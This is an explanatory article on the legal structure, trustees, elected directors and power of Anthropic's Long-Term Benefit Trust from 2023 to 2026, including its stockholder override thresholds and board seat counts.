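# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: its trustees, the directors they elect, and how far its power reaches

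## How the Trust was set up in 2023 and who its first trustees were

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five people who choose most of the board of directors of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. The trustees own no stock in the company and take no share of its profits. Their power comes from Class T stock, a special class of shares that pays its holder nothing but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023. The company told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that preceded its stock market listing, that the directors the Trust elects will make up a majority of the board.

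The trustees choose the directors and, when a seat on the Trust falls vacant, the next trustee, but they run nothing themselves. The Trust's effect on Anthropic therefore depends almost entirely on the trustees' judgement, and the first five were also responsible for choosing their successors.

### Why Anthropic wanted more than a public benefit corporation

A corporation's board of directors oversees the company and selects the chief executive, who hires everyone else with the rest of the leadership. In an ordinary company, the board answers only to stockholders, who elect directors and can remove or sue them. Companies also often pay directors in stock. In its announcement of the Trust, Anthropic argued that these arrangements push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first, even if the law lets them consider other interests.

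The company argued for changing this because of externalities, the effects, good or bad, that a deal has on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a corporation over the harm it might do them, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities, including national security risks, economic disruption, threats to humanity as a whole and large benefits to health. It thought that law and social norms had not caught up.

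Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit Delaware company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit.

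Hardly anyone can enforce this duty. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people who stand to benefit. Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance the interests involved, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The board must report to stockholders on its pursuit of the public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless the company's own rules require it. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in May 2024 that this corporate form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Read literally, the statute is a mandate, but Israel's description fits how it works in practice, because members of the public can't sue if they think the board has neglected the mission.

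A later case shows how much discretion directors have. MPower Financing, another Delaware public benefit corporation, ran short of cash in early 2025, and a committee of its independent directors approved a rescue that let two lenders raise their combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Some stockholders sued. When control of an ordinary Delaware company changes hands, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The court dismissed the suit under a provision that protects any informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

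Anthropic's directors have a good defence against angry stockholders if they hold back a profitable model because they think it dangerous, and much the same defence if they weigh the danger and release it anyway. Because the law leaves this choice to the board, it matters a great deal who chooses the directors and who can remove them. Anthropic reached that conclusion in 2023, reasoning that the public benefit form allowed directors to weigh the public interest but gave them no personal incentive to do so and made them accountable only to stockholders.

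Anthropic said that safety and commercial success usually went together, and that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or commercial strategy. It had extreme events in mind for the Trust. One of its examples was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, rather than put being first to market above everything else.

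### The Class T stock and its schedule

Anthropic first included the idea for the Trust, then called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", in the investment documents for its first large funding round, the Series A, in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company reworked the legal structure and looked for members. When its Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets out the rights of each class of shares, to create the Class T stock for the Trust alone.

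In October 2023, John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman explained how the Trust works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article on a Harvard Law School forum on corporate governance. Morley, a Yale law professor, and Berger and Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, disclosed that they had served as Anthropic's outside counsel in designing and drafting the arrangement. Their article and Anthropic's announcement are the main accounts from 2023, and both come from the people who built the Trust. In mid-2024 an outside blog, AI Lab Watch, obtained the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and published a reading of it, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

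The board was to have five seats. The Trust would have the right to fill one at first, then two, then three. Anthropic said publicly only that these steps depended on time and funding, and that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, the third seat passes to the Trust on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determines that the company has raised $6 billion in total, whichever comes first. A reader quoted this clause in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

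By May 2024 Anthropic had passed its fundraising milestones, and TIME, which had seen a copy of the incorporation documents, reported that the Trust's share would rise to two seats that July and three that November. The November date implies that the board made its $6 billion determination eight months earlier, around March 2024. The Trust thus gained the right to a majority about two and a half years before the backstop date. Holders of voting common stock would fill one of the remaining two seats, and holders of certain preferred stock, the kind that investors buy in funding rounds, would fill the other. Anthropic had created a seat for its Series C and later investors at the same time as the Class T stock.

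Anthropic gave two reasons for the slow start. It called the Trust an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes. It also supposed that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more once the company has large effects on society. Tying the steps to fundraising fits the second reason fairly well, since money raised is a rough measure of how big an AI developer has become.

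The trustees' power to elect directors gives them only indirect control. Even with three of the five seats, they could not dismiss the chief executive, the president or any other employee, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* appeared two weeks after the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, the rival that Anthropic's founders had left. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back five days later. Anthropic's investors and clients wanted to know whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Israel said it could not, partly because directors elected by the Trust owe the same legal duties to stockholders as every other director. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto who had spoken with Anthropic while it was structuring the Trust, disagreed. When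 TheWrap raised the possibility of a repeat, Hadfield replied, "Yes, I think we could."

Hadfield's argument is stronger, at least on the formal powers. A board selects the chief executive, so three like-minded directors out of five could presumably replace that person. Directors do have the duties to stockholders that Israel pointed to, but in a public benefit corporation those duties leave them wide latitude. A director whom the Trust can remove also has at least one more reason to listen to the trustees than a director chosen by investors does.

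The certificate also entitles the Trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. For example, from July 2024 Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total voting power. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a 2% threshold, but admitted not knowing how much that would burden the company. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers described these notice rights as a veto. The notice gives the trustees time to object, talk to directors or use their power over board seats, though five days is short for any of these. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

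### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) permits purpose trusts for any declared purpose, charitable or not, that is not impossible to attain. The Trust's property is Anthropic's Class T stock, which the company's lawyers said in 2023 had very little financial value. The five voting trustees make the decisions, and a professional trust institution in Delaware serves as an additional, administrative trustee with narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware law and courts.

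The Trust's purpose mirrors the company's. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances the pursuit of profit with its mission and with a commitment to the people its conduct affects. This duty does not require them to put safety above everything else, and two trustees could disagree about whether a given release was responsible.

Because the Trust has no beneficiaries to hold the trustees to their duty, someone else must be able to do so. Under Delaware's statute, a purpose trust's terms can appoint an enforcer, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if nobody is left to serve. People with an interest in the trust's purpose may petition the court about the choice of enforcer, but a "general public interest" is not enough. Delaware legislators have since amended the section, and according to the bill summary on Plural Policy,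 a purpose trust's terms may now give one enforcer the exclusive right to sue.

In Anthropic's case, the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the Trust, gives the power to enforce the Trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The lawyers gave no figures for either threshold, and outsiders could not look them up because Anthropic had not published the agreement by mid-2024.

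AI Lab Watch's author worried that this clause might give Anthropic or its investors a straightforward way to subvert the Trust. The author later reported in the LessWrong discussion that an independent person had called it a normal feature of Delaware law, relevant only if the trustees break the rules. The statute supports that reading, since a purpose trust would be odd without someone to enforce it. But the clause can still be lopsided in effect, because the parties who can take the trustees to court are the company and its investors, whom the trustees are there to check. A stockholder could sue trustees for neglecting profit, but a citizen who thought they had neglected humanity could not, which is the same gap that Anthropic had found in the public benefit form.

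A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse on certain grounds. Its lawyers gave the examples of protecting customers' confidential information and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort that far outweighs what the Trust would gain.

### How people become trustees

After the first group, the sitting trustees elect new ones. The lawyers compared this to a hospital board, which also fills its own vacancies. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but the trustees make the final choice. Terms last one year so that trustees are regularly reviewed by their peers. Trustees can evidently serve more than one term, since Neil Buddy Shah, the first chair, still held the post in 2026.

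Trustees may not hold equity in Anthropic, and the company pays them only for their time and service. Anthropic restated these terms in 2026 when it announced a new trustee. The equity ban does not automatically extend to the directors they elect. Under Delaware's public benefit statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against the mission.

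Anthropic chose the first five trustees itself, outside these rules, because there were no trustees yet to elect them. It said that its board had chosen them after a year-long search and interview process, looking for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. TIME wrote that Anthropic's executives had picked them. The two accounts partly overlap, since the board included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. The first trustees would hold the company to account and select their own successors.

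### The first five

Shah was chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation, and had earlier worked at GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends where to donate. Kanika Bahl was chief executive and president of Evidence Action, a development nonprofit. Zach Robinson was interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, an organisation closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute that has long worked on national security. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had founded the Alignment Research Center.

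Anthropic listed the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* counted only Matheny and Christiano as AI safety experts among the five. Shah and Bahl knew how to run large organisations that measure their results in lives improved. That experience is useful for judging a company's conduct, but it doesn't make someone able to assess a dangerous model.

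The trustees' links to effective altruism drew comment after the OpenAI crisis because some of the directors who removed Altman had ties to the movement, as did Sam Bankman-Fried, the former head of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. TheWrap counted at least two trustees with connections. Robinson was linked through Effective Ventures, and Christiano wrote prolifically on the movement's forums. It added that many effective altruists are longtermists, who hold that the lives of people in the far future matter as much as lives today. Longtermists tend to be very cautious about AI, while critics say that guessing at the distant future can lead them to act rashly. TheWrap did not point to any decision by the trustees that reflected these ties, but the ties do suggest that the search for trustees drew heavily on circles where worry about AI was already common. Matheny and Christiano, whose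 work was most closely related to that worry, had both left the Trust by the end of April 2024.

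## Departures, the first directors and doubts about the Trust's power, 2023 to 2025

### Two trustees leave

Matheny left in December 2023, three months after Anthropic announced the Trust. Anthropic later said he wanted to avoid potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Few people seem to have noticed his departure. When TIME reported Christiano's resignation at the end of May 2024, it named Matheny among the original trustees but did not mention that he had left too.

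Christiano resigned to work for the US government. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, the federal standards agency (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). His work there included evaluating the most advanced AI models, which would have been hard to do while also choosing directors for a company that makes them.

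Christiano later became a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he took a governance role at OpenAI, where he had led alignment research from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, instead said that he would join its own board and its safety and security committee, but would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He kept his government post and agreed to recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

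Under an agreement with California's attorney general, Christiano's new committee can halt the release of a model, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. Anthropic's trustees lack this power and would have to work through the directors they elect.

The first replacement, Richard Fontaine, joined the three remaining trustees in June 2025, about eighteen months after Matheny left. Fontaine was chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic said his appointment addressed the growing overlap between AI capabilities and geopolitical risk.

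Fontaine restored the national security experience that the Trust had lost when Matheny left, but nobody replaced Christiano's technical knowledge. Anthropic expected the trustees to advise it on reducing AI's risks as well as to choose directors, and the lack of a technical specialist matters more for the advice. The fifth seat stayed empty for the rest of 2025.

### Directors elected late

The Trust was also slow to fill seats on Anthropic's board. Vox reported in 2023 that the trustees would elect a fifth director that autumn, but they elected no one until the following spring. On 29 May 2024 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent.

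Anthropic's case for Kreps was mostly commercial. The company cited his experience building technology companies and his knowledge of data infrastructure, which it expected to help with its growing number of business customers. Daniela Amodei also mentioned his commitment to responsible AI. Investors might well have chosen him too, so his election is weak evidence that the Trust would pick directors whom investors wouldn't, though this doesn't make him a poor choice.

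In the same announcement, Anthropic said that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. The board therefore still had four members: Kreps, the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

On 28 May 2025, the Trust elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder and chairman of Netflix and its chief executive for more than 25 years. Hastings had served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. He had also given hundreds of millions of dollars to charter school networks and, recently, $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. In Anthropic's announcement, Shah cited Hastings's business record, philanthropy and interest in AI's effects on society.

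The Trust's right to elect directors grew much faster than its use of that right:

| Date | Directors the Trust could elect | Directors it had elected |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 29 May 2024 | 1 | 1 (Kreps) |
| July 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| November 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| 28 May 2025 | 3 | 2 (Kreps and Hastings) |
| End of 2025 | 3 | 2 |

Anthropic's fundraising gave the Trust the right to choose three of the five directors, but the trustees still had to choose them. This difference is easy to miss. One reader who commented on the AI Lab Watch post about the certificate reasoned that the Trust probably had three directors because Anthropic had raised more than $6 billion. In a statement Anthropic published in January 2026, Shah looked back on the trustees' work and named only Kreps and Hastings as directors they had appointed. In April 2026, when it announced another appointment, Anthropic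 said for the first time that Trust-appointed directors were a majority, about seventeen months after the Trust had gained the right to appoint a majority.

From November 2024, the certificate left only two of the five board seats to other stockholders. All five seats were filled once Hastings joined in 2025. If the allocation had not changed, one of the three directors whom the Trust had not announced as its own must have held a seat that the Trust could fill. That director was probably Daniela Amodei. The trustees could have replaced her but evidently chose not to, at least for the time being.

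An Anthropic employee who defended the Trust in an online discussion in 2025 pointed out that Anthropic had set no deadline for the trustees to use their rights, and thought it fine to spend a few months finding the right person. That is a fair defense of the delay of about eight months before Kreps joined, but it is less convincing for the later seats, which the Trust left unused for much longer. The trustees could still have elected someone quickly in a crisis, but a new director would have had little time to learn how the company worked.

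### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

On 27 May 2024, two days before Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Lab Watch blog, published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large or who held the votes. Stein-Perlman argued that the override might be easy to use if a few investors, such as Amazon and Google, held enough votes, and that the Trust Agreement could contain other weaknesses that outsiders couldn't check because it was secret.

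The override could make the Trust fail even if stockholders never used it. Trustees who expected to lose their powers if they angered investors might avoid angering them. This is the strongest part of Stein-Perlman's case, because it doesn't depend on investors being hostile.

Stein-Perlman also suspected that Anthropic kept the percentages secret because they would make the Trust look weak. He could hardly imagine how else publishing them would hurt the company. One commenter suggested instead that the Trust's powers might be strong enough to alarm investors, who had just watched OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence and of some investors' dislike for it. Neither explanation can be ruled out, and the secrecy alone is poor evidence for either.

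He accepted that someone else might need power over the Trust, for example if it collapsed or acted illegitimately. He demanded that Anthropic publish the agreement, say whether the Trust had elected anyone, and commit to announcing changes.

Other readers disputed the word "powerless". One argued that it would fit only if investors could easily stop the trustees from doing their job, such as by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. This reader compared the trustees to a US president, who has real power even though Congress can override a veto. Another reader answered that a veto is worth little to a president whose opponents control a disciplined supermajority. The answer depended on the size of the supermajority and the distribution of votes, neither of which Anthropic had published.

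Anthropic's staff said little in reply. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, told Stein-Perlman that he expected the company to publish more about its governance. Israel, the general counsel, addressed the concern about Amazon and Google in an interview with TIME published the same week. He said that neither company held voting shares, so neither could elect directors or count towards a supermajority. This ruled out the two most obvious candidates for a hostile takeover of the Trust. Holders of Series B stock, much of which FTX had originally bought, had no votes either. Israel did not say who held the voting shares.

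### Why Anthropic wanted an override

Anthropic had explained in 2023 that it wanted the Trust to be hard to undo when the stakes were high. It also wanted a way to change the design if it turned out to be flawed, because it thought such experiments rarely work the first time. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes. For changes they did not agree to, it provided a "failsafe" that required a supermajority. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power, because Anthropic expected experience to reduce the need for changes while the stakes rose.

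The company's lawyers, Morley and colleagues, described the same failsafe differently, writing that it protected stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions. Stockholders could use it even if the Trust's design had no flaw. For example, the trustees might one day do exactly what Anthropic created them to do and support directors who held back a profitable model, which would cost stockholders money. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers mentioned any requirement that stockholders first show that something had gone wrong.

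Morley and colleagues also set out the other ways to make major changes. The trustees and stockholders could agree to them, as could the trustees and directors until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The same processes applied to the Trust Agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the Trust and the company.

### The thresholds in the certificate

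Stein-Perlman's June 2024 post about the certificate on AI Lab Watch quoted the thresholds in full. Accounts that give them as 75%, rising to 85%, are correct but leave out half of the rule. Stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights under the certificate in either of two ways:

- **By total votes.** Holders of at least 75% of all voting power had to agree, not counting the Trust's own Class T stock. In November 2025, a year after the Trust gained its third seat, the figure rose to 85%.
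- **By separate classes.** Until November 2025, this took a majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A preferred stock and a majority of the other voting preferred stock. From then on it took 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred.

The March 2025 version of the certificate kept the same thresholds for late 2025.

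The class vote can succeed with far less than 85% of the total. Suppose stockholders other than the Trust have 100 votes. The real distribution was not public, so the numbers below are invented, and they assume founders hold only common stock.

| Holders | Votes | Needed for a class vote before November 2025 | Needed for a class vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 40 | More than 20 | 30 |
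| Series A investors | 12 | More than 6 | 6 |
| Other voting preferred investors | 28 | More than 14 | 21 |
| Employees and other common stockholders | 20 | None | None |
| Total | 100 | More than 40 | 57 |

In this company the founders and all the investors have 80 votes, so even they would need five more from employees or other common stockholders to reach 85. Any group with more than 15 votes could block the change by voting against it together. The founders, the later investors and the employees could each do that, but the Series A investors could not, because the other three groups have 88 votes.

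A class vote could pass without any employees' votes. After November 2025, 57 votes would be enough if they came from the right holders, and before then just over 40 would have been enough. The example supports Stein-Perlman's view that the bar was "pretty low" until November 2025.

Investors could not have overridden the Trust by themselves in this example, because they have only 40 votes between them and a class vote cannot pass without the founders. In the real company, too, the founders could block any class vote, and they could block a vote by total if they held more than 15% of the votes. The override therefore seems to give outside investors less power over the Trust than Stein-Perlman had feared, but the trustees have little protection if the founders and investors want the same thing.

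The certificate also required at least 75% of the board to approve any amendment to the Trust's rights. The trustees' delay in electing directors weakened this protection. On a five-person board, 75% means four directors, so if the Trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to agree. But from May 2024 to May 2025 the board had four members, and the Trust had elected only Kreps. If the rule counted only sitting directors, the other three could have met the requirement without him. Once Hastings joined as the Trust's second director, at least one of the two would have had to agree.

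### Why Stein-Perlman softened

At first Stein-Perlman found the certificate only slightly reassuring. He saw no major problem in it, but he was not a lawyer and still had not seen the Trust Agreement. He then tried to work out who held the voting shares and gave up, partly because some Series C shares carried votes and others did not. In the process, though, he learned enough about the stock to call the thresholds, tentatively, "super reasonable".

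He had changed his mind about the override without learning who could use it, so his new view is an informed impression, not a finding that the Trust was safe. He was still worried that the trustees had not replaced Matheny or Christiano, and that nobody had filled Muehlhauser's board seat. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least let someone he trusted read it and report any serious concerns, but this was no longer a high priority for him.

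The Anthropic employee who defended the pace of appointments in 2025 also thought that outsiders underrated the Trust. The employee argued that it would be extremely difficult to change, without the trustees' approval, the Trust's right to elect a majority of directors. Anthropic also consulted the trustees about changes to its safety policy and gave them reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before release. Critics in the same discussion accepted that the Trust had strong formal powers, but doubted that trustees with little AI expertise and other full-time jobs would use them against the company's leaders.

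By March 2025 the certificate also contained a new limit on the board. For certain matters listed in a private contract with investors, the board might need approval from either the director elected by preferred stockholders or 61% of the directors. Three directors elected by the Trust would make up only 60% of a five-member board, just short of that threshold. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic had removed this clause from the certificate by October 2026, though the contract may still give the investors' director some special powers.

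### The override that was missing from the certificate

In June 2026, Fortune (2026) discussed a paper comparing the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic, and called the power of a supermajority of Anthropic's investors to end the Trust a "kill switch". The certificate that Stein-Perlman had read gave the founders a large part in any such vote, so the power never belonged to investors alone. It was also unclear whether the certificate included that power.

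loops, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, looked for it in October 2026, after Anthropic had amended the certificate to prepare for its stock market listing. The writer found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. The certificate did allow the conversion of Class T stock into ordinary common stock, which would end its special voting rights, but only if the Trust consented and a supermajority of several classes of stock agreed. Since Anthropic had said that stockholders could act without the trustees, loops inferred that the override must be in the unpublished Trust Agreement.

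Stein-Perlman had nearly reached the same conclusion in 2024. He wrote in a footnote that the Class T stock seemed to last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic seemed unable to take away the Trust's powers while the stock existed. He wrote that this reading "seems crazy", because it made the amendment thresholds hard to explain, and set it aside. But he also wondered whether Anthropic's remarks about a failsafe referred to the Trust Agreement.

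The inference is reasonable, because Morley and colleagues had said that the agreement and the certificate shared one set of amendment processes, including a vote by stockholders alone. The agreement therefore probably used the same 75% and 85% thresholds, but only its text could confirm this. The certificate also did not settle whether the Trust could elect anyone it liked, because it referred to a separate Voting Agreement that was also private. As loops pointed out, that contract might require the Trust to choose directors in a particular way.

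The writer urged Anthropic to publish both documents and thought it might do so as part of the listing. Anthropic filed its prospectus nineteen days later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

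## New trustees and a board majority, January to October 2026

The Trust changed more in the first ten months of 2026 than in the previous two years. Three trustees joined and three left, including one of the new ones. The directors it elects became a majority of Anthropic's board in April but lost that majority in May. By late October, Shah was the only one of the first five trustees still serving.

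### A judge joins and two founding trustees leave

On 21 January, Anthropic (2026) announced that the Trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, and had served in three US presidential administrations. He knew AI mainly through policy work and had co-led a California working group on the most advanced models. Shah said the Trust needed people who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between countries. Cuéllar said AI's rapid progress made it urgent to build institutions that combine private enterprise with civic responsibility.

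Bahl and Robinson left at the same time. Anthropic said only that they had concluded their terms, and neither gave a reason for leaving. Both praised the company's leaders in statements that Anthropic published, but departing trustees would probably do so whatever they thought.

This left Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar as the only trustees, and nobody joined them until July. During those months the Trust made its most important choices so far.

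### How the Trust got its majority

Chris Liddell joined the board on 13 February. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) noted his key role in taking General Motors public, useful experience for a company that would list its own shares that November. Anthropic instead stressed his judgement and his work across technology, public service and governance. Liddell said the governance of a transformative technology mattered as much as the technology.

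Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was elected to the board on 14 April. Anthropic said his election gave directors appointed by the Trust a majority of the board, and *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026) gives the same date for the majority. Narasimhan is a physician who had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and early in his career he worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programmes in India, Africa and South America. Daniela Amodei compared Anthropic's work to his because both involve bringing powerful technology to many people safely. Narasimhan said he was joining because Anthropic was setting the standard for developing AI that benefits humanity.

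The board had five seats in 2025 and seven members by April 2026. The Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven since February, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Anthropic never named the fourth Trust-appointed director. It had credited the Trust with electing Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, but its announcement about Liddell said only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows AI safety, first thought Liddell was the fourth, but after a suggestion from Stein-Perlman decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. In October, loops reasoned that Liddell must hold a Trust seat because the two Amodeis held the two seats elected by common stockholders and Yasmin Razavi held the one elected by preferred stockholders.

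The loops account is more convincing. Daniela Amodei probably held a seat that the Trust could have filled in 2025, but the larger board had room for both Amodeis among the stockholders' directors. If Kingston's later guess were right, Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, would have been one of the Trust's four directors, and the outsiders it elected would not have formed a board majority.

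### Kreps leaves and the board splits evenly

The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May, about two years after the Trust elected him. loops presumed he had a conflict of interest but did not say what it was.

His departure left six directors. Under the loops reading, the Trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and stockholders had elected the two Amodeis and Razavi. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation lets the chief executive break a tie if he is also a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was a director, so his side would win most tied votes.

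Suppose the board had to decide whether to release a model that the Trust's directors thought too dangerous and the stockholders' directors thought safe enough. With all seven seats filled, the Trust's four directors could block the release four to three. With Kreps's seat empty, the vote would be three to three, and Amodei could approve it.

Amodei presumably could not break a tie in a vote on his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest. But a motion normally needs more votes for it than against it, so the Trust's three directors would still have to win over one of the others. The vacancy therefore left them unable to decide anything by themselves. The directors do not have to vote in these two groups, and no split between them is publicly known.

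The trustees kept the right to elect a fourth director and could have restored the majority at any time. They had not done so by 7 October, four and a half months after Kreps left, when loops wrote that the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat". The Trust is not known to have filled it by early December. The trustees had also filled fewer seats than they were entitled to in 2024 and 2025, but this time the delay gave the chief executive a casting vote.

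The three remaining Trust directors held important posts. Hastings was lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus published on 27 October. Daniela Amodei chaired the board and sat on its nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic was exempt because the Trust's power over the board made it a "controlled company". That power was meant to keep the board independent of management, but the exemption allowed a senior manager to help choose directors. Daniela Amodei had no vote on the Trust's choices, although the trustees must give her committee advance notice when they appoint a new trustee, as Zinner reported.

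### Bernanke arrives, Cuéllar changes sides and Stubbs joins

On 9 July the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for research on banks and financial crises. Bernanke said AI could have a very wide range of effects, depending partly on the institutions people built around it. Anthropic wanted his help in understanding how AI would affect jobs and economies, and said he would also contribute to its economic research. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called the appointment a deliberate signal from a company that relies on its reputation for safety.

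The Trust had four members for less than a month. On 4 August Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments worldwide. He would report to Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He had taken over Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences only in July, and he left it on 10 August (Social Science Space, 2026, *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role*).

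In a statement quoted in the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026), Cuéllar said that AI governance was at a "critical inflection point" and that present choices would decide whether AI improved lives or brought enormous risk and growing inequality. That explains why he wanted to work on AI policy, but it would also have been a reason to stay on the Trust.

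The Trust appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, on 21 October. Stubbs belonged to one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up. He was the first project scientist for what became the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024 and a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Stubbs had recently written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models can answer the same question differently each time. Stubbs said he used AI every day and, as a grandfather, wanted to help make sure it benefited humanity in the long run.

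He filled one of the Trust's two empty seats. According to Zinner, Anthropic's final prospectus, issued in November, still listed five trustee positions, with one vacant. No appointment to the fifth is known from the weeks that followed. Kingston had seen only three trustees in late summer and wondered whether stockholders had voted to shrink the Trust, but the five positions in the prospectus indicate that they had not.

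The table lists everyone who has served on the Trust and every director it has elected. A dash means the person was still serving in late October 2026.

| Name | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustees** | | | |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | September 2023 | – |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | September 2023 | January 2026 |
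| Jason Matheny | National security | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and foreign policy | 21 January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | 9 July 2026 | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | 21 October 2026 | – |
| **Class T directors** | | | |
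| Jay Kreps | Data software | 29 May 2024 | 22 May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Streaming media | 28 May 2025 | – |
| Chris Liddell (probably elected by the Trust) | Corporate finance and government | 13 February 2026 | – |
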